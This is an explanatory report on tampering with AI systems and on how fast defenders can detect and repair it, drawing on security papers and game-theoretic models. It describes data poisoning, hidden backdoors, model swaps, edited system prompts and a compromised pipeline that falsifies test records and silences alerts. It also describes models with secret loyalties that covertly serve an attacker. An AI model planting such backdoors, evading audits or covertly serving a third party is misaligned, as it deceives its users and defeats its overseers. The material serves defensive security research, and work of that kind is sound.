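# Tampering with AI systems: what it costs attackers and how quickly defenders can detect and repair it

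## What tampering with an AI system is, and how its timeline is measured

Tampering with an AI system is an unauthorised change to the data a model learns from, to the numbers it has learned (its weights), or to the code and settings that build and run it. The models at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text or computer code by predicting one small piece after another. Training on enormous collections of text adjusts a model's billions or trillions of weights. These weights, rather than rules written by developers, determine how the model responds.

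An altered AI model is awkward to inspect. In ordinary software, an unauthorised change is a line of code that somebody can, in principle, read. Malicious training examples, however, can skew a model's outputs without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They treat tampering as a breach of integrity, which is a traditional concern of information security alongside confidentiality (keeping the weights from being stolen) and availability (keeping the service running). The harm from such a breach depends a good deal on how long people keep using the altered system, so the timeline needs as careful a definition as the attack.

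### From collected data to a running service

Many people handle a model before anyone types a question into it. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) divide this process into 32 stages. A new stage begins whenever there is a change in who can reach the material, what they can reach, or what permission they need. The stages come from earlier literature, not from measured attacks, so they show where tampering could happen. A coarser division is enough to follow the argument.

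Developers first collect text and code from the public web, so an attacker only needs to publish something that the developer's crawler will pick up. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a variant in which the attacker buys a web domain that a published dataset still lists and replaces the content there. Placing chosen examples in training data is called data poisoning. The planted page has no effect until pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text across the whole collection. Interfering with pre-training from the inside is much harder, because the attacker needs access to the developer's training machines or to code that runs on them. NIST treats control of source code, including third-party libraries, as a separate capability from control of data.

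Fine-tuning is the next, shorter phase, in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant by training it on example answers and human judgements about which of two answers is better. Most of this data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect an attacker to need an insider. An insider can see the filters that poisoned examples must pass, and the data may well be vetted less strictly than web data. If a developer trains on user ratings, outsiders can also tamper without an insider by giving bad answers a thumbs-up. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds three other routes: the starting model, which may already carry a planted behaviour; the fine-tuning interfaces that companies offer to customers; and adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights that people share freely. Tampering at this stage can remove a model's refusals or teach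 it new, hidden behaviour.

After training, a model's weights are stored as files. Anyone who can write to that storage, or to the public hub from which customers download the model, can replace the whole model with another. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap, and it bypasses any precautions taken with the training data. Batzolis and colleagues mention a subtler version, in which a model looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves only after a user compresses it to save memory.

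The serving software loads the weights and answers requests. An attacker with administrator access, or with control of a component the software depends on, can alter the configuration or switch off the filters on the model's output. The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It is plain text, so anyone allowed to edit the settings can change it, and the change applies from the next request. The retrieval store is a collection of documents that the system searches when a question arrives and copies into the model's input. Write access to one document can be enough for an attack. As NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a planted passage can work as a command without any change to the weights.

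Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that the word "poisoning" is insufficient on its own, because the poisoned object may be pre-training data, a retrieval collection, a stored memory or even a monitoring log. The difference matters most for repair, since an operator can delete a bad document from a retrieval store in minutes, but nobody can delete a web page from a model that has already learned from it. Batzolis and colleagues point out that feedback from the running service often returns to the training data, so tampering that happens after one model is deployed can affect the training of the next.

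### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne classify attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. They consider it relatively easy to notice because developers run benchmarks and save checkpoints (copies of the weights from known points in training) with a record of how well each one performed, so a sudden drop in performance stands out. In a separate blog post, Banerjee is less confident, because some sabotage could make the model worse at real work without changing its benchmark scores, and developers in a hurry may never check the records.

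Subversion makes the model work for the attacker. Its mildest form is systematic bias, in which the model leans the same way on every relevant question, so evaluators can find the bias by asking enough of them. Removing it is harder. Banerjee and Aarne say that it is difficult to trace a bias to particular examples among trillions of words, and that later training tends to suppress the overt part and leave subtler patterns behind. Systematic bias is therefore quick to detect but slow to repair, which is one reason to treat detection and repair separately.

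A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a nonsense string or something less specific, such as signs that the code belongs to a government contractor. Researchers usually report a backdoor's strength as its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. This rate does not measure how long the backdoor would take to find.

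A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to covertly serve a particular person or group across many situations. It may or may not have a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne mean the kind without one, where the model itself works out how to advance the attacker's interests, and they rank it as the most severe long-term threat. They say the poisoning technique that creates a simple backdoor might create this kind of loyalty in a more capable model. They judged that models at the time lacked the necessary awareness and agency but might soon acquire them.

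### The clock

The timeline of a tampering incident has five main events. Insertion is when the change enters the developer's data, weights or settings. First harmful use is when the change first does damage. Detection is when someone discovers the change. Containment is when the altered component can do no more harm, and repair is when a verified clean system is back in service.

Time to detect, which security reports call dwell time, runs from insertion to discovery. Time to contain and time to repair both start at discovery. The exposure window is the period during which people are using the altered system, and it may not match any of these intervals.

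General computer security has long measured dwell time, the time an intruder goes unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and one family of malicious software went unnoticed for nearly 400. Victim organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. There is no strong reason to expect tampered models to follow the same distribution as these network intrusions, because a backdoor, unlike an intruder in a network, can sit in a file without doing anything.

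The measures can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Someone poisons a coding assistant through public web pages so that it adds a security weakness to any project with a certain feature. The nine months in service come from the fictional scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, and the other dates are made up.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2027 | The attacker publishes the last page and stops work |
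| 20 March 2027 | The developer's crawler copies the pages (insertion) |
| June to November 2027 | Pre-training and fine-tuning produce the backdoored weights |
| 11 January 2028 | The developer releases the model; the exposure window opens |
| 2 May 2028 | A customer's project contains the trigger (first harmful use) |
| 11 October 2028 | A researcher at the company finds the backdoor (detection) |
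| 13 October 2028 | The company withdraws the model (containment) |
| 20 October 2028 | The company's previous model, trained before the pages existed, is back in service after checks (repair) |

The attacker finished more than eleven months before anyone could use the model. The time to detect is 571 days and the exposure window is 276 days, with the damage falling in the last 164 days of that window. A company would report a delay of nine months if it counted from release and nearly nineteen if it counted from insertion. Evidence can also be lost before detection. Kutscher warns that because logs are usually kept for only 90 days, investigators cannot see how a long intrusion began. A 90-day log of the crawler's activity in March 2027 would have expired in June, before the release and before anybody had a reason to look.

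The nine-day repair time understates the damage because it covers only a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, and customers lose whatever the newer model could do. To get a clean version of the newer model, the company has to find the pages, remove them and train again, which could take months. The weaknesses that the assistant wrote into customers' software between May and October also remain. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, these weaknesses are the catastrophe, because nobody can tell the safe code from the rest.

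Only tampering early in the path leaves a long gap between the attacker's last act and the start of the exposure window. The window opens at once when an attacker alters a system prompt. It also opens quickly when a system keeps learning from its users, as did Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in under 24 hours.

### Why the attacker's effort does not convert into defender hours

The research does not establish how many hours of defence correspond to a given amount of money spent on an attack. Such a conversion would be convenient, but the units themselves are part of the problem.

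Studies of poisoning usually count the poisoned documents an attack needs, but that number depends partly on how well the developer filters its data. Banerjee and Aarne start from an experiment in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned text, the attacker must supply a hundred times as much, about 29 million tokens. If it catches 99.9%, the attacker must supply 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. These figures assume that the filter catches poison at a constant rate. An attacker who has learned how the filter works can write examples that pass it and may need hardly any extra.

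Money is a poor measure of what limits the most powerful attackers. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the likeliest attackers and that budgets barely constrain them. States run short of undisclosed software flaws to exploit, may not want to use one on a minor target, and worry about getting caught. Access isn't really a quantity, because permission to edit a web page differs in kind from permission to write to the storage that holds a company's model weights. How hard it is to get the second kind depends on whom the attacker can bribe or deceive.

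Another measure is the attacker's working time. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by the security firm AISLE, describes one person making backdoored coding models on a single graphics processor, training each for between 14 minutes and a few hours. Those times exclude the work of getting a careful organisation to install the model, which may be far greater.

The hours a defender spends depend mostly on where the change was made and on what the defender kept. An attacker might spend months acquiring the credentials to edit a system prompt, and an operator with a saved copy could undo the edit in about an hour. Planting a handful of malicious web pages costs almost nothing and can force a new training run. Defending can also make the model worse, because a stricter filter removes good data along with the bad.

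### Where an asymmetry could come from

An attacker needs only one way in, so the defender has to watch all of them. Batzolis and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on the automated pipeline that moves a model from training into service. Whoever controls the pipeline could introduce a poisoned model, falsify the records so that the model seems to have passed its tests, disable the filters and silence the alerts, all from a single point of entry. An attacker who gets in may still fail. Someone who poisons public data, for example, cannot control whether the examples survive filtering or have the intended effect, and Banerjee adds that later training may remove their effect.

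The defender may also not know what to look for. NIST cites a result that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data. This is probably a bigger problem for defenders than the number of ways in, but Banerjee suggests that backdoors with wider effects are harder to hide. A backdoor that triggers on all American code would do enormous damage, but he thinks it quite plausible that someone would find it by accident in testing before release. One that triggers only on an obscure string is easier to hide but affects only the systems where that string appears. He also suggests that only a few planted behaviours are dangerous, which would shorten the list a defender has to search for.

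But defenders have an advantage if they hold a trusted reference copy, a version known to be clean that the attacker does not control. They can then detect tampering without guessing what the attacker wanted. The operator computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights in service and compares it with the hash of the reference copy. Any difference is cause for alarm, however the altered weights behave. The operator can check source code, system prompts and datasets the same way.

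Comparing hashes does not work during training because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, the weights change constantly and there is no stable hash to compare against. A match also proves only that the model in service is the one the developer approved. In the invented case, the hashes would have matched on all 276 days, since the approved model was the poisoned one and no clean version had ever existed. The company needed a provenance log, which is a record, protected against later change, of what went into the model and where it came from. It then needed a model audit, which is an investigation of the trained model for hidden behaviour.

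The copy also has to be kept where the attacker can't reach it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list preventing rollback among the things a malicious insider can do. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups attacking ordinary networks now deliberately target backups and delete them from cloud storage. He advises companies to keep backups outside their main login system, on storage that nobody can overwrite.

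## Mathematical models of how fast defenders must find and repair

Security researchers have long used mathematical models to work out how quickly a defender must act. These range from a one-line inequality to games in which the attacker decides whether an attack is worth the effort. Nobody has fitted the models below to data on tampered AI systems. They can show which quantities matter and how they combine, but the values of those quantities have to come from experiments and incident records.

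### Protection, detection and response

The one-line inequality P > D + R comes from the security writer Winn Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998). It means that protection must last longer than detection and response combined. A safe that takes an hour to crack is good enough if guards notice the burglar and arrive within ten minutes. Schwartau also describes the opposite case, a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. The alarm and the police take a total of 121 seconds to respond, so the robbers have 121 seconds.

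Schwartau advised network managers to work on detection and reaction, which they can time, because nobody can really measure how long a network's protection will hold. A reviewer for the website Attrition liked the concept but complained, in *book review.time based security*, that Schwartau's book gave no grounded method for applying it to a working network.

The rule does fit the invented case of the poisoned coding assistant. The first harmful use came 409 days after insertion (P), and containment came 573 days after insertion (D + R). The damage happened in the 164 days between them. When an attacker edits a system prompt, P is close to zero, so the attacker can do harm for almost all of D + R.

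But P was long in the invented case because training takes months and no customer happened to start the wrong kind of project until May. The quality of the company's defences had little to do with it. The rule also assumes the attack happens and leaves out its cost, so it can't show whether a faster defender would have deterred the attacker.

### FlipIt, a game of unseen takeovers

Schwartau's rule needs a detection time, so it doesn't cover intrusions that are never detected. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models these as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move at any time. A move takes money or effort and gives the player control, but the other player doesn't see it happen. The defender moves by resetting the resource, for example by changing the password or reinstalling the server,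 which works whether or not anybody has noticed a break-in.

Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus their average cost of moving. Costs are expressed as time in control, so an attacker whose takeover has a cost of 10 days must stay in control for 10 days to break even.

Suppose the defender resets every x days and the attacker takes over every y days. Each starts at a random moment, and neither learns anything about the other's timing. Write k_D and k_A for the cost of one move by the defender and by the attacker. If resets are at least as frequent as takeovers, the chance that a takeover falls in any given gap between resets is x/y. It falls at a random point in the gap, so the attacker keeps control for x/2 days on average. The payoffs per day are:

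- attacker: x/(2y) − k_A/y
- defender: 1 − x/(2y) − k_D/x

If takeovers are more frequent than resets, the attacker gets 1 − y/(2x) − k_A/y and the defender gets y/(2x) − k_D/x.

In the first case, the attacker's payoff equals (x/2 − k_A)/y, which is negative whenever x is less than 2k_A, whatever the value of y. Attacking more often than the defender resets only lowers the payoff further, so the attacker does best by not attacking. If k_A is 10 days, the defender can deter the attacker by resetting more often than every 20 days. With resets every 19 days, for example, a takeover gives the attacker 9.5 days of control on average, less than the 10 days needed to make it worthwhile.

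The 20-day figure holds only if the attacker doesn't know the schedule. An attacker who can tell when the last reset happened, perhaps because a stolen password stopped working, will attack right after each reset and keep control until the next one. A takeover then gives the attacker x days instead of x/2, so the defender has to reset more often than every 10 days.

Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, calculated what this difference could cost. They imagine a company with 10,000 cryptographic keys, each worth $4 a year to a thief, and an attack that costs $10,000 and captures all of them. The attack costs as much as the thief would gain from three months of control, so replacing the keys at least every three months deters a thief who can see the timing. Every six months is enough against one who can't. If a replacement costs $1, hiding the timing cuts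 the annual bill from $4 to $2 per key. They also consider a cloud provider that has some chance of noticing each stolen key. A thief who takes more keys is then more likely to lose everything, and the safe interval grows to 248 days, so detection and frequent resets can partly replace each other.

A defender who can't reset that often does better to reset at irregular intervals. Suppose an informed attacker has a takeover cost of 10 days. If the defender resets exactly every 30 days, the attacker is in control almost all the time. If the resets still average 30 days apart but are equally likely on any day, the date of the last reset no longer helps the attacker predict the next, and the defender is in control about two-fifths of the time, according to the formulas of van Dijk and colleagues.

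In *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags changed the game so that attacks take time. Their attacker sees every reset but needs a random period to get back in, and the attempt fails if another reset happens first. If an attempt takes 10 days on average and costs as much as 10 days of control is worth, their formula shows that resetting about every 18 days is enough to make attacking unprofitable. If takeover were instant, the defender would have to reset every 10 days. They also found that a regular schedule is best for the defender, contrary to the advice in FlipIt, because hiding the reset times doesn't help against an attacker who gains nothing by waiting for a good moment.

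Laszka and colleagues also noticed that deterrence can undermine itself, because once the attacker gives up, the defender saves money by no longer resetting, which makes attacking worthwhile again. In their model, this situation has no stable outcome unless continuing untargeted attacks, such as mass phishing, give the defender a reason to keep resetting. A defender who can credibly commit to a reset schedule avoids this problem. I expect routine automatic resets to be a more credible commitment than a security budget that somebody has to justify every year.

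### Resetting to a poisoned master copy

Operators of AI systems can apply the FlipIt approach quite directly by reloading the weights, the system prompt and the serving software from a master copy every night, without waiting for evidence of tampering. Bowers and colleagues recommend something similar for virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which an operator can restore from a clean image in a couple of minutes. Easy resets help the defender a great deal. If each reset subtracts one day of control from the defender's score and each takeover subtracts ten from the attacker's, the periodic game settles at a reset every 20 days and a takeover every 200, and the defender is in control 95% of the time.

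All of this assumes that a reset returns control to the defender. If the master copy is poisoned, a reset reinstalls the attacker's change. The attacker pays once and keeps control through every later reset, so the cost per day of control approaches zero, and no reset schedule is fast enough to deter the attack.

Van Dijk and colleagues suggest an extension in which each move works only with some probability. If the successes were independent, the extension wouldn't capture this failure, because a defender whose resets worked half the time could reset twice as often and get the same number of successful resets on average. Resets to a poisoned master copy all fail for the same reason, so reloading the approved weights every night would not have helped the company in the invented case.

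Frequent resets are therefore a good defence against an attacker who alters the running system, but they do not help if the attacker altered the data months earlier. In that case, the defender has to find the change before repairing it.

### The discovery-and-repair game

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats finding and repairing as two separate things a defender can buy. In its Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a plan first, and the attacker responds after seeing it.

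The defender chooses a discovery rate, m, and a repair rate, μ. Discovery means finding and closing a weakness before anyone exploits it, through automated testing or people hired to attack the system, and takes 1/m on average. Repair means ending a compromise that has begun, and takes 1/μ on average. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort, a, to spend looking for the weakness. Each unit of effort costs c_A, paid in advance, and raises the attacker's search rate by r, the attacker's search productivity. During a compromise, the attacker gains v per unit of time.

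Both sides' search times are random and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of success in the next hour is the same however long the search has already lasted. When two such searches race, each side wins with a probability equal to its share of the combined rate. The attacker gets in first with probability ra/(ra + m), and the attacker's expected payoff is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A × a

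The first term is the value of an average compromise multiplied by the chance of achieving one. Each extra unit of effort adds less to that chance than the unit before, while the cost per unit stays the same. So if the first small piece of effort doesn't pay for itself, no amount of effort will. When a is very small, the probability of success is close to ra/m. A unit of effort then brings in vr/(mμ) and costs c_A. The attacker stays away if vr/(mμ) is no greater than c_A, which rearranges to

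m × μ ≥ vr/c_A

This is the deterrence condition. The right-hand side is large when the target is valuable, searching is productive or effort costs little. The two rates are multiplied on the left-hand side, so a defender can make up for slow discovery with fast repair, or vice versa, though a rate near zero is very hard to make up for.

If the condition fails, the attacker adds effort until the expected gain from one more unit equals its cost. Setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives ra + m = √(vrm/(c_A μ)), and the probability of compromise is then 1 − √(mμc_A/(vr)). Dividing that probability by μ gives the expected compromise time, averaged over all weaknesses, including those the defender closes before they cause a compromise.

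The table shows the results for vr/c_A = 4. Its last two columns show the same race for an attacker who keeps searching at the rate that was best against m = μ = 1, which might happen if the defender improved without the attacker noticing.

| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Probability of compromise | Expected compromise time | Probability, attacker doesn't adjust | Time, attacker doesn't adjust |
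|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate cuts the probability of compromise from 0.50 to 0.29. The expected time compromised falls to 0.29 with doubled discovery but to 0.15 with doubled repair, because faster repair makes compromises both rarer and shorter. They become rarer only because the attacker has less to gain from getting in and is discouraged from trying. If the attacker doesn't notice that repair is faster, the probability stays at 0.50 and compromises are only shorter.

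Discovery and repair also have costs. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the defender must raise both rates to deter an attack, the cheapest way is to set them in inverse proportion to their unit costs. If the unit costs are equal, the defender in the table should raise both rates to 2. Deterrence may still cost more than the harm it prevents. In one of their examples, again with vr/c_A = 4, the defender does best by spending a little on each and accepting a one-in-three chance of compromise.

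Their result for cheap attacks is more relevant to data poisoning, since publishing a few web pages costs very little. They cut the attacker's cost to an eighth, which raises vr/c_A to 32, and make a unit of repair twice as expensive as a unit of discovery. The defender's best plan is still to spend all the extra money on repair, because when attackers are so hard to keep out, removing them quickly is a better use of the money. Compared with a defender who can buy only discovery, the expected compromise time falls from 0.79 to 0.30 and the total of spending and losses from 6.57 to 4.10. The probability of compromise falls only from 0.79 to about 0.73.

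Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration. They also simulated the game and got results close to their formulas, which is a check on the algebra but not on whether real attackers behave this way.

### Repairs that fix whole families of attacks

The same paper has a simpler result about how much a single repair achieves. Suppose 100 different attacks work against a system and each round of testing tries one of them at random. If a repair blocks only the attack that the test found, progress is quick at first and then very slow. The first round is certain to find something new. When one attack remains, each round has a 1% chance of finding it, so the expected wait is 100 rounds. Finding all 100 attacks takes about 519 rounds on average, which is the sum of the expected waits, 100/100 + 100/99 and so on down to 100/1.

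If the 100 attacks fall into ten families of ten, and each repair blocks a whole family, the defender needs to find only one attack from each family. The expected number of rounds is 10/10 + 10/9 + ... + 10/1, or about 29. Even if each repair had only a 50% chance of blocking its family, the total would be about 59, provided that failed repairs didn't undo earlier ones.

For tampering, the natural family is everything that came in by the same route. An operator can hunt for bad documents in a retrieval store one at a time, or remove everything a compromised account ever uploaded. Rolling the weights back to a checkpoint from before the intrusion also clears every later change, including those nobody found. But the operator has to know when the intrusion began, and recording that information is one purpose of a provenance log.

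A rollback conflicts with another of the paper's assumptions, that repairs last, because returning to an older checkpoint also discards any legitimate fixes that developers have trained into the model since. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless requests that it must still accept. Testing the restored model against that collection would show the operator which fixes were lost.

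The speed-up also requires testing to have a reasonable chance of reaching each family. If a family has one chance in 10,000 of turning up in a round, the expected wait for it is 10,000 rounds, however many attacks it contains. A backdoor with an obscure trigger is one such family. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will eventually close every hole in a fixed, finite set if each has some minimum chance of discovery per round. When the set keeps growing, as it does for a developer who keeps adding new web data, they can prove only that each particular hole eventually gets closed, and some may be open at any given moment.

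### How much of this applies to tampering

Majumdar and Chavan write mainly about malicious inputs, such as a document containing hidden instructions that an AI assistant obeys. Closing the weakness usually ends that kind of compromise, because the attacker needs it every time. Tampering, however, leaves an altered component in the system. If somebody steals the credentials to a company's model storage and plants a backdoor, changing the credentials stops the next attack but doesn't remove the backdoor. The operator has to both close the route and replace the altered component, and μ has to cover both jobs. The game fits an edited system prompt or retrieval store fairly well because those are quick to replace, but it fits poisoned pre-training data badly.

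The repair rate μ also depends on detection time. The paper defines μ from the start of the compromise, and nobody can deliberately repair something they haven't noticed, so 1/μ is the time from compromise to discovery plus the time to contain it. In the invented case, the damage went on for 162 days before discovery and two days after. Halving the containment time would have cut the total from 164 days to 163, while halving the detection time would have cut it to 83. For this kind of tampering, "doubling repair" in the table would therefore mostly mean faster detection, and how feasible that is depends on measured detection times.

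Scheduled resets are the exception, because they end compromises that nobody has noticed. With a clean master copy and a reset every 20 days, a compromise that begins at a random moment lasts 10 days on average, even if nobody detects it. Without a clean copy, repair depends on finding the change, and theorists have proved that some backdoors evade detection. For those backdoors, testing does not raise m and monitoring does not raise μ. A good method of auditing models could raise both rates, since a company can use it before and after release. In the game, defenders pay for each rate separately, so the game probably undervalues such a method.

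The assumption of exponential times matters less on the defender's side than it appears to. If discovery always takes exactly 1/m, instead of a random time with that average, the deterrence condition is the same, because the value of the attacker's first unit of effort depends only on the average. This follows from a short calculation that isn't in the paper. However, an attacker who isn't deterred does better when the discovery time is fixed. With vr/c_A = 4 and both rates at 1, the probability of compromise is 0.75, compared with 0.50 for exponential times.

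The assumption matters more on the attacker's side, where it implies that even a little effort gives some chance of success. Poisoning may not work that way. If planting a backdoor takes about 250 documents, as in the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne start from, the first 50 may achieve nothing. The first unit of effort is then worthless, which can be mistaken for deterrence even though the full campaign is still well worth the effort. A defender facing such a threshold has to compare the effort and value of the entire campaign.

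The game also requires the attacker to see the defender's rates. Someone who publishes poisoned pages in 2027 can't know how well a company will audit its models in 2028, and companies have good reasons not to reveal exactly what their audits look for. An attacker who underestimates the defence will attack anyway, and the defender gets only the smaller improvements in the last two columns of the table. Publishing test results or the average time to restore a system might help deter attackers without revealing the audit methods.

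Deterrence is least plausible against states, whose budgets barely constrain them. In the game, such an attacker has a very large vr/c_A. If this ratio is 400 instead of 4, and the discovery and repair rates are both 1, the probability of compromise is 0.95. Doubling the discovery rate lowers the expected compromise time from 0.95 to 0.93. Doubling the repair rate, which also accounts for the time it takes to notice the compromise, lowers it to 0.46.

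## What theory proves about detecting and removing hidden changes

Work in cryptography proves that some backdoors evade detection, and related work in learning theory proves when a defence can succeed. Each result holds only for a certain kind of model and a defender with access to certain information. Most concern classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories, and apply only partly to language models.

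### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider whether a bank could detect a backdoor in a loan application classifier that it pays an outside company to train. In their example, the classifier is accurate but also approves any application whose least significant digits have the right values, and the company sells those values to applicants.

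The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature with the public key alone. The company adds a signature checker to the finished classifier. The checker tests whether one part of each application is a valid signature for another part, and overrides the classifier's decision if it is. Ordinary applications fail this check, so the original classifier's decision stands.

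"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The bank can't find even one input on which the classifiers differ, because that would amount to forging a signature. The proof covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An inspector who has the weights still can't find a working trigger, but might notice the checker, because the construction doesn't hide it.

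The second construction defeats an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a regular pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret to any input flips the answer. Telling these numbers from untampered ones would require solving lattice problems whose difficulty modern encryption relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof, under a different assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard building block.

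The second proof doesn't cover language models, because they have many layers and training changes all of them. In the second construction, anyone who sees one triggered input can learn to trigger the backdoor at will. The signature-based construction doesn't have this weakness, because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can resist both full inspection and copying.

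Further training is not guaranteed to repair a model either. The same paper proves that an attacker can rebuild any network, making it modestly larger, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) no longer changes it. A defender would probably notice that training had changed nothing, though, and would then have good reason to discard the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

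Two of the same researchers later showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

A defender can work out the correct answer for an input by querying the suspect model only on other inputs. Suppose the correct answers follow the line y = 2x + 1, and an attacker has altered the model to return 100 when x is 7. To find the answer for 7, the defender queries the model at random points, say 2 and 4, and gets 5 and 9. The line through those points gives 15 at x = 7, which is correct. Some of the random points may be corrupted too, so the defender repeats the process and takes the median of the results.

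With more input dimensions, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the input of interest. The number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. The defender also needs no new training examples, whereas learning the rule from scratch takes more examples as the dimensions increase. But in the basic version, the model's ordinary errors can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of dimensions.

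The method assumes only that the suspect model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small sample. Its assumptions about the task are more demanding. The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Every input in a known region must be equally likely, and the attacker must have no control over the correct answers or the distribution of inputs. Ordinary text seems unlikely to meet these conditions.

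Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that removing a hidden change can't always take less work than retraining. If the correct answers have no structure, a correct answer for one input gives no information about any other, so querying the model is no better than collecting new labelled examples. The proven method for fast repair therefore depends on the task having a simple structure that the defender knows.

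### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it is possible to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The operator could then block that input and keep the model in service, which would contain the tampering without repairing it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

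1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, and may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which it is.

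The order matters because an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing the original function could make the two cases look identical. For example, if every function must answer "yes" on exactly one input, the attacker could choose an original that answers "yes" only on the trigger and a backdoored version that answers "yes" only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function with one "yes" and an unrelated input, and could only guess which case it was. When the attacker has to choose the original first, the backdoored function must answer "yes" on the trigger, which reveals the backdoor.

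With unlimited computation, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender trains many new models on small samples labelled by the suspect function, takes a vote of their answers on the input in question, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. The samples are small enough that most miss the altered inputs.

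With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof limits the failure rate to about 1.5%. If d is a billion, the backdoor must affect only one input in a trillion for the same guarantee to hold. Rarer backdoors are easier to handle in this game because the defender already has the suspicious input, although they are harder to find by testing before release.

With limited computing time, the defender can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for all polynomial-size circuits, which can compute roughly anything a program of reasonable size can. Even with the complete program and the actual trigger, the defender does barely better than guessing. The proof assumes both one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that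 nobody can tell which of two identically behaving programs was scrambled.

Some classes of model allow a much quicker defence. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep into the tree an input travels, since a random input rarely goes down a very long branch of an untampered tree. This takes no longer than running the tree once. The paper calls for similar defences for neural networks, based on how a model reaches its answer, but gives few examples. It also notes that the defender in its impossibility proof would win easily if given the secret key used to build the function. Records of how a model was made can therefore help even when inspecting the finished model does not, although a malicious supplier would be unlikely to hand over the key.

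### Outvoting poisoned data

Some defences have guarantees against attackers who can only add or remove training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much damage any one example can do. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many slices, based only on its content. The developer trains a separate model on each slice, and the models vote. An inserted example lands in only one slice, so it can change only one vote.

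Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a program is harmful, and "harmless" wins by 611 votes to 389. Each switched vote narrows the gap of 222 by two, so 111 switches produce a tie. The result is therefore certain to survive 111 inserted examples, whatever they contain, if ties go to "harmless", or 110 if ties go to "harmful". Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an insertion, which can affect two slices and so switch two votes, so a guarantee of 111 covers 55 altered examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the guarantee to backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't have worked without the poisoned data.

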